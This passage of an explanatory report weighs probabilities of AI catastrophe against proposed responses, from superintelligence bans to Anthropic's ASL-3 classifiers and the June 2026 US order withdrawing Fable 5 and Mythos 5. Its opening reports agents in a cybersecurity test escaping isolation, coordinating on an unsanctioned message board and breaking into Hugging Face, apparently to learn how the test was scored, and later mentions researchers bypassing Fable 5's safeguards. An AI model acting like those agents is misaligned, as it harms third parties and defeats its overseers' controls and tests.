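The incidents of 2026 bear more directly on control. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

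Such cases show that developers' safeguards can fail, and that many agents can take part in the same failure. They do not give a failure rate, because calculating one requires the number of times agents had the chance to misbehave, just as calculating the confidence of a smuggling rule requires the number of passengers it flagged. There is also no record of how often such incidents lead to a catastrophe.

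Without that record, each side can accept the evidence and keep most of its view. Suppose the worried group and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project both thought such incidents ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes's theorem, the worried group should raise its probability of catastrophe from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both groups would have responded correctly to very strong evidence and would still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely. In Silver's example of the September 11 attacks, the second plane was strong enough evidence to bring almost everyone into agreement, and no AI incident so far has come close to that.

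An incident might not justify a higher p(doom). Cappelen and colleagues argue that accidents could save humanity by persuading governments to ban more powerful AI, and some LEAP forecasters also expected warning events to lead to protective rules. If the break-in led the moderate optimist to cut the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 40%, and to raise the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 60%, the chance of destruction would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%, compared with 6.25% before.

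Some people have become more worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes a p(doom) of 46% to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The new statement has a shorter time horizon, but readers could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 40%, much as Kent's colleagues disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant.

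A better test will come from smaller disasters. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031, which works out at about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. They completed the survey before the July break-in, so repeating it could show how much that incident changed their forecasts. With enough questions of this kind, the panel could build a record of forecasting AI accidents. Its members would still have to judge how likely an accident that kills 50 people is to be followed by one that kills 800 million.

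## What probabilities of AI catastrophe are used to justify

People who give similar probabilities of an AI catastrophe can want very different responses to it. Evan Hubinger put the risk at over 10% in September 2026 while backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Both continue to build AI, although Axios points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from an aircraft. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task.

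Musk and Amodei may still be weighing likelihood. A developer who expects rivals to build superintelligence anyway could believe that quitting would barely reduce the danger. But a p(doom) figure alone doesn't show how much any particular action would change the probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this complaint in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One commenter replies that every policy leaves some risk, so Yudkowsky would still have to say whether "prevent" means cutting the chance to 10%, 1% or zero.

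Critics suspect that people use probabilities of AI catastrophe mainly to authorise actions. A danger serves as a possibilistic licence when people use it to authorise an action without weighing the downsides, and would take the same action however much the estimate plausibly changed.

### Statements without a number

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They gave no probability, but the comparison implies a rough one, since anyone who put the chance at one in a billion would hardly rank it with nuclear war. They also asked for no particular law, budget or deadline, so Altman could sign the statement and continue developing AI.

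On 22 October 2025, a coalition of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed, sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes this call as building on earlier letters such as the Center's own. The Center's letter had called only for making the risk a priority, and neither it nor the 2025 statement contains a probability.

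Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, denies that it is a ban in the usual sense. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it merely requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On this reading, developers bear the burden of proof, much as drug companies do. Evidence of safety could then end the prohibition, although it is hard to prove that a machine is safe before anyone has built it. The signatories also do not say what level of risk they would accept, and one might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe while another insisted on one in ten million.

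The condition about public support does not depend on the danger. Voters could reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, to keep their jobs or their say over the future. That is a claim about consent, and a poll is reasonable evidence for it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, instead said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by counting everyone except the 5% who supported the present lack of regulation as an opponent of the race.

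For several signatories, the case for a prohibition depends on how much benefit would be lost. The actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" for superintelligence, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary", because they expect controllable AI tools to supply the benefits. If they are right, a prohibition would sacrifice very little, the break-even probability of catastrophe is close to zero, and nobody has to estimate the danger precisely. If only a superintelligence could cure certain diseases, people would die of those diseases under a prohibition, and its supporters would need a probability of catastrophe to justify it.

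In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a third statement that gave no probability. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (TheZvi, 2026) stresses the same distinction between preparing to slow AI and slowing it. Preparation requires fairly few resources, and governments could use the tools later if the evidence got worse. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can therefore support preparation for the same reason as someone who expects catastrophe.

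### Arguing from 10%

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from a number and ask for much more. They work at MIRI, whose leaders think extinction far likelier than 10%, but they argue that "only" a 10% chance would be enough to justify a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these powers:

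- It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some models had already passed by 2025, and monitor runs above 10²².
- It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities.
- It would outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments already impose strict safety measures, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and have far fewer potential victims. If that comparison justifies a halt at 10%, it would seem to justify one at 0.1%. They name no probability that would be too low to justify a halt. But nuclear regulators mostly let reactors run under strict conditions, which resembles licensing AI more than halting it. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because nobody,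 including a regulator, knows how to make a superintelligence safe. That is a separate argument, which requires estimates of how much a halt would reduce the risk compared with a milder measure.

Their proposal is not quite a possibilistic licence, because they consider its drawbacks. They concede that a halt would forgo benefits, hurt industry, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian government, though they do not put figures on these drawbacks. They say leaders should weigh likelihoods and consequences when deciding how long the halt lasts, and they suggest conditions for ending it, such as several years of success in solving problems in controlling AI. After Iraq, the risk of a needless war deserves more attention. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and governments could respond to violations with sanctions and then with "other means at their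 disposal". A mistaken report of a secret data centre could lead to war, as mistaken reports of weapons did in 2003.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone on Earth. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot choose its goals precisely. Training an AI to be helpful could leave it wanting something strange, just as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals, they argue, would have little use for humans and would easily defeat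 them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for action close to what Scher and colleagues propose. Governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could result in superintelligence. According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, the book leaves no room for building the technology more slowly, and holds that even Safe Superintelligence, a company set up by former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever, should close. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, is more flexible. It describes its thresholds as guesses and allows that governments might prefer to take smaller steps first.

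Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether an AI with bad goals would actually defeat humanity, and how the world will change before such an AI exists. On the third, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". The July 2026 statement, which followed the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, is some evidence against that, though it only asks for tools and doesn't show that anyone would use them.

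Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To reach that figure by multiplying the answers to Kraus's three questions, a person would have to be about 99.8% sure of the worst answer to each. Someone 80% sure of each would get 51%, which would hardly weaken the case for a halt if a 10% chance is enough to justify one. Kraus argues that the book's confidence is premature, but adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

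*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book by arguing that its thesis is about what will happen, not how confident readers should be. The distinction is sound, but a government must decide how likely the thesis is to be true before acting on it. That probability also affects which harms are acceptable. If everyone will otherwise die, almost any measure that leaves survivors is justified, even one that carries a serious risk of war. If the probability of that outcome is 10%, a halt that carried a serious risk of nuclear war could easily be the worse choice.

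### Price and the *Challenger* launch

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already does harm today.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused rubber seals in its booster rockets to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen the problem six months earlier. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous, and their managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials were appalled, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then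 overruled the engineers.

NASA's management said its goal was no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the rate at about 1 in 100. Suppose losing the shuttle would cost $5 billion and a delay would cost $5 million. Launching is then worth the risk only if the probability of losing the shuttle is below 0.1%, so the managers' figure supports launching and the engineers' figure supports waiting. The engineers also had data on the seals, and anyone who doubted them could have tested a seal in the cold.

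Price acknowledges some differences between the two cases. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and NASA had procedures for hearing them. The AI researchers are warning about a machine that does not exist yet, and no institution is clearly responsible for judging their advice. He says less about the downsides of caution. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, while a halt to AI research might last decades. The analogy therefore supports listening to worried researchers much more than it supports doing whatever they recommend.

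Price adds that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, he notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to convict few innocent ones. In AI, he thinks, wrongly dismissing the danger would be so harmful that the people who dismiss it should carry the heavier burden. But Douglas's examples suggest that the harm done by a false alarm matters too. A patient wrongly suspected of having a heart attack loses an afternoon, while an innocent defendant can lose years. Setting up a research programme in response to a false alarm would be more like wrongly suspecting a heart attack, while outlawing a field of research, with prison for those who continue, would be much more like convicting an innocent person.

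### Pascal's mugging

If tiny chances of vast harms count, they might determine every choice. Philosophers call this worry Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill 100 quintillion people by magic if the victim refuses. Even if the victim gives the threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, the expected toll is 100 million deaths. If the victim becomes more sceptical, the mugger can name a larger number.

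Price calls the objection reasonable, but says any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, which a mugger lacks. He also thinks the objection is not really relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

A high claimed probability does not help by itself, since a mugger can claim 10% as easily as anyone else. Price's answer therefore depends on the experts being credible, and their figures come from judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain. His answer is also hard to square with the low risk threshold he sets. He takes commercial aviation as a guide, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. At that rate, AI would be roughly as dangerous to each person as a single flight. A great many strange stories could exceed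 such a low threshold. People can investigate many of them, but they cannot reorganise the world economy for each one.

### Separate bars for investigating and halting

The arithmetic of expected loss gives every measure its own bar. With invented figures, suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and governments are considering three measures:

| Measure | Cost | Chance that it would prevent the catastrophe | Break-even probability |
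|---|---|---|---|
| Research into the danger | $10 billion | 1% | 0.1% |
| Tools for slowing AI later | $100 billion | 5% | 0.2% |
| A worldwide halt lasting decades | $20 trillion | 50% | 4% |

An official who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% would fund the research and the tools but reject the halt. An official who accepted 10% would support all three. If the halt cost $100 trillion, its break-even probability would be 20%, so 10% would not justify it. Another reason to fund the research is that its results could change the estimate before anyone has to decide on the halt.

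People often treat a probability high enough to justify listening to a warning as high enough to justify acting on it, without noticing the difference. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduces an interview with Soares by saying that if there is even a chance he is right, we should hear him out. That is sensible, because hearing him out takes an hour. Kraus's remark that even a small chance of extinction is too high sounds similar, but it could support anything from a research grant to a global ban, depending on what people think would be lost under a ban.

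These differences between measures can disappear if the assumed loss is large enough. In his sceptical essay *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) multiplies the hazard by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He notes that an estimate of the exposure could include every human life until the Sun burns out. If that made the loss in the table a million times larger, the break-even probability for the halt would fall to 4 in 100 million, and almost any estimate of the probability of catastrophe would justify halting. The same assumption would also magnify the dangers of halting. A small chance that the coalition's powers led to a permanent dictatorship would threaten the same billions of years of human life, so the calculation could no longer show which danger to avoid.

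### Low numbers and no numbers as reasons for doing nothing

Dismissing the danger is also a decision, and the same question applies to it. *Nature*'s editors called the warnings fearmongering, and an article in *The Washington Post* called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Price objects that *Nature* cannot have had the expertise to rule the danger out. Nor can we judge a danger's probability from the fact that it is hypothetical, since a *Challenger* explosion was also hypothetical until it happened. Using the word to end a discussion ignores the danger's probability, just as arguing that "we cannot rule it out" does.

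Some sceptics do offer numbers. Yann LeCun's estimate, under 0.01%, is below every break-even probability in the table. If it is right, even the research is a waste of money. A careful official would allow for the chance that LeCun is wrong. Suppose they give a 95% chance that 0.01% is right and a 5% chance that 10% is right. Their overall probability is then 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.5%. That is high enough to justify the research and the tools, but far too low to justify the halt. To reject the research on these figures, the official would have to be more than 99% sure that the 10% estimate is wrong.

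A low probability can also cover only part of the danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and so mistakenly dismiss the whole risk. He thinks the deeper problem is the power such a system would give anyone, including the means to create dangerous technologies. If the chance of a rogue AI were 0.1% and the chance of people destroying civilisation with AI's help were 2%, a sceptic who quoted only the first figure would understate the total risk by a factor of about 20.

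Benthall argues more convincingly for focusing on mundane harms because they are far more likely than extinction. This could justify spending most of a fixed budget on them. It would justify spending nothing on preventing extinction only if the remaining money would also do more good when spent on mundane harms. Price thinks regulators should deal with both, partly because decisions about today's AI limit what people can do later.

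### The review of 81 papers

The most systematic criticism of the case for AI extinction comes from technology assessment, a field that studies the social effects of new technologies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 papers on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that mentioned the subject only briefly, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81. They examined how each paper defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what it said about the economic and political conditions that AI depends on.

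Bareis and colleagues describe calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates as "very widespread", but do not say how many of the 81 papers contained one. They think numbers give an "aura" of objectivity and turn authors into experts. Shendruk complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Bareis and colleagues also call the numbers performative, meaning that stating them pushes people to act. They suggest that someone who says a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a certain percentage is implicitly telling others to adopt it.

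People may hear such a claim that way, but officials also need this kind of figure to reject a measure. On the table's assumptions, a halt costing $20 trillion that cut the probability of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points would save an expected $1 trillion, so an official should turn it down. The review's own example of political influence also suggests that the numbers matter less than the review claims. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction, which contained no number.

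Bareis and colleagues make an argument close to Amoore's. They borrow from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann the idea that speculation about technology turns "if this were possible, we would have to act" into a demand to act now. Amoore likewise thinks that the "if" and "then" of a security calculation matter more than its figures. Bareis and colleagues found few papers that drew on the humanities and social sciences, the fields of scholars like Amoore, and they suspect that critics publish outside the databases they searched. Their sample also leaves out the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

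Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers discussed chips, investment, politics or the power of large companies. This omission is a serious weakness and a reason to trust the papers' forecasts less, because an AI cannot grow without computers and money, and governments can interrupt the supply of both. Bareis and colleagues go further, however, and conclude that the predicted futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible possibilities that policymakers must treat as a priority. The papers' weak arguments deserve little weight, but the danger could still be real for reasons they missed.

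### Whether a useful warning can be true

A warning can be used to justify action and also be true. After 2001, American officials argued from mere possibility about al-Qaeda's interest in a nuclear bomb and about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Pakistani scientists had met bin Laden, but Iraq had destroyed its weapons years before. Officials used the two warnings in much the same way, so only evidence from Pakistan and Iraq, and not a study of how officials used the warnings, could show which danger existed.

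Critics often question AI companies' motives. *Nature*'s editors suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people took it for "fear marketing". Price would filter out attacks on motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice, as these do.

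Bayes's theorem shows how much an expert's motives should affect the weight of a warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is serious, and then hears an expert's warning. If the expert would give it 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 80% of the time when it is not, because warnings are good for business, the official's estimate should rise only to 5.6%. If the expert loses by speaking out, and would do so 90% of the time when the danger is serious but only 10% of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise to 32%. A resignation like Coxon's should therefore usually count for more than a chief executive's interview. A warning that the expert would have given in any case should leave the estimate at 5%, so exposing a motive can remove a reason to raise the estimate but is no reason to lower it below 5%.

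Someone who would demand the same action whether the probability of catastrophe were 1% or 90% is using the number as a licence to act and has little need to get it right, so other people should give it less weight. They should also ask about the action's downsides, which that person may never have examined. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a ban may depend on leaders understanding that they and their families will die if AI development continues. Campaigners who believe this have a reason to sound certain, much as the British government had a reason to drop the caveats from its dossier on Iraq. This does not show that they are exaggerating, and Yudkowsky was deeply pessimistic in public for years before the book appeared.

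A critic who wants to lower the estimate has to argue about AI itself. In one of the 81 papers, the philosopher David Thorstad does so, arguing that runaway growth in machine intelligence is unlikely because chips are improving more slowly and research is yielding less for the same effort. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is evidence against that forecast for now, though a slowdown over the next few years would support it.

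## AI models restricted because a danger could not be ruled out

AI companies and the US government have restricted models without stating how likely a catastrophe is. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two newer models after researchers found a way around the safeguards meant to stop one of them from helping hackers.

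### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic's rules for releasing models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, list dangerous abilities in advance and set the level of protection each requires. One is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against both misuse and theft. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model also needs them if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold for that ability.

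That second condition puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe, much as the Bush administration put it on Iraq. Uncertainty alone can trigger the safeguards, so the rule is possibilistic in form. Unlike Iraq, an AI developer can meet the burden. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and released it under the ordinary level 2 protections. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4, which is less capable than Opus 4, did not approach the threshold.

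*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on the tests, with stronger results on tasks about acquiring viruses, more worrying behaviour in sessions with experts, and greater skill at using tools. Some outside testers said the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tried before. The tests used proxy tasks because it would be unethical to ask a novice to build a weapon. A high score shows that a model can help with some of the steps, but it is weaker evidence that a novice could complete all of them. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", and it was still investigating whether the protections were necessary when it released the model.

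OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under its own rules, OpenAI treated the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies responded to a possible danger as if they had established it, as Cheney's rule requires. But their response was fairly cheap, which makes it much easier to defend. Suppose an attack would cost $1 trillion, and safeguards costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of one. The safeguards would be worth their cost if the chance of an attack were above 1 in 10,000 a year. Withholding the model might remove the danger but cost $5 billion a year, which would be worthwhile only if the chance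 were above 1 in 200. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 should therefore add the safeguards and release the model. Anthropic appealed to its test results and to caution, and did not present a calculation like this, but its decision is consistent with one.

### What the safeguards cost users

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that scan users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic trained them on invented examples of forbidden uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but touched on weapons. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

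They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's advisers had told it that making such weapons takes a long time and many steps, so an attacker would need repeated help. The company was much less concerned about single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests, but only in a "narrow range of traffic", and to add moderately to its computing costs. Organisations it had vetted could get exemptions. It also said it might return to level 2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But Anthropic had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders had to trust it not to relax its rules when they became expensive to follow.

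Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for the hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

Expected loss can justify blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose a needless block wastes 50 cents' worth of a programmer's time, because a less capable model answers instead, while helping an attacker does $10,000 of harm on average. Blocking a request is then worthwhile if the chance that it comes from an attacker is above 1 in 20,000. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the classifiers would inconvenience 999 innocent people for each attacker they stopped, but would still prevent about twenty times as much harm as they caused.

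In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic gives a looser reason, saying it accepted many false positives because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". This describes how bad the harm could be but not how likely it is, so on its own it would justify blocking every question about biology. Anthropic must have had some sense of where to stop, but a biologist whose question the safeguards block cannot tell from the stated reason what evidence would get the question through.

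### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to the company, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defending their software, and made Fable 5 available to everyone else.

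Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

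Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. The regulation does not define how high a risk has to be to count as unacceptable. When the department requires a licence on this ground, it presumes that it will refuse one.

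The department did not publish the order, but journalists saw copies. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military intelligence using the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. He appears to have named the danger without giving evidence for it, and neither report mentions an estimate of its likelihood.

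The order covered every foreigner in the world, not just those from the countries in the regulation. Commerce had often sent private letters of this kind, but to restrict chip sales to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. One argument for this breadth is that a Chinese spy could open an account through a company in Canada. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted similar reasoning when it let governments screen all passengers from outside the EU. But that argument would apply equally to any powerful AI model, and the department restricted only two.

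### What the Amazon researchers found

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. How much they unlocked is disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

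Anthropic says the method only got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When it gave the same tasks to other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could repeat the test.

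Withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can use another. Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion and the withdrawal costs users $200 million. If the withdrawal halves the chance of an attack, it breaks even when that chance is 4%. If it removes only a hundredth of that chance, because other models would do nearly as well, it saves at most $100 million even when an attack is otherwise certain, so no probability of attack could justify it.

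Four members of the House of Representatives asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked for the factual basis of the "unacceptable risk" and the criteria for lifting the order.

An official could still have worried that the Amazon method was the first sign of something worse. Anthropic said that probably no company could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers inside and outside the company, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That makes it less likely that an easy one existed,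 but doesn't rule out a difficult one. A person close to the company told Reuters, whose report Dawn carried, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials reversed their decision within three days because of one new finding.

Withdrawing the models also created dangers. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, saying it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. The same models help attackers find flaws and defenders fix them, so an official who thought only about the worst case could argue either for withdrawing Mythos 5 or for giving it to more defenders.

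The administration's second reason for the order was Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and had not taken the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details at first and that the company never refused to fix anything. If a developer refused to fix a flaw, that would be a good reason to expect more harm from its model. But the accusation could also be a pretext, and the two sides were already in conflict. The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

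Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this history makes it hard to tell whether officials acted for safety or to hurt a company they disliked. That suspicion is a reason to publish the evidence, so that others can check the finding without having to trust whoever reports it.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before Congress. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of Commerce that tests AI models. By then the government had been defending the order for a month without showing a careful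 assessment in public, though it may well have had one.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", and he reserved the right to change the terms. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, which is reasonable if the main worry was who could use it.

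Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

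Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* points out that it was unclear which of these changes persuaded officials. Lutnick referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that the new classifier had reduced them. If so, officials did respond to evidence about danger. If the promises of cooperation mattered more, officials may have been using the order to get the company to cooperate.

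According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described their view accurately, it is hard to see why the department found Fable 5 so much worse on 12 June than on 30 June.

Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government, saying each day offline disrupted its product and left its engineers idle, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. It dropped the case once access returned, so the court never decided whether the department had the power it claimed. Mayer Brown gives two reasons to doubt that it did. The department had told companies for years that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it authority over such use, which suggests that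 some legislators thought it had none.

### A licence without published conditions

The order changed how other companies release models. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not authorise licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote the paper, accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model and that the June order may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to write the rules, with disclosure and court review.

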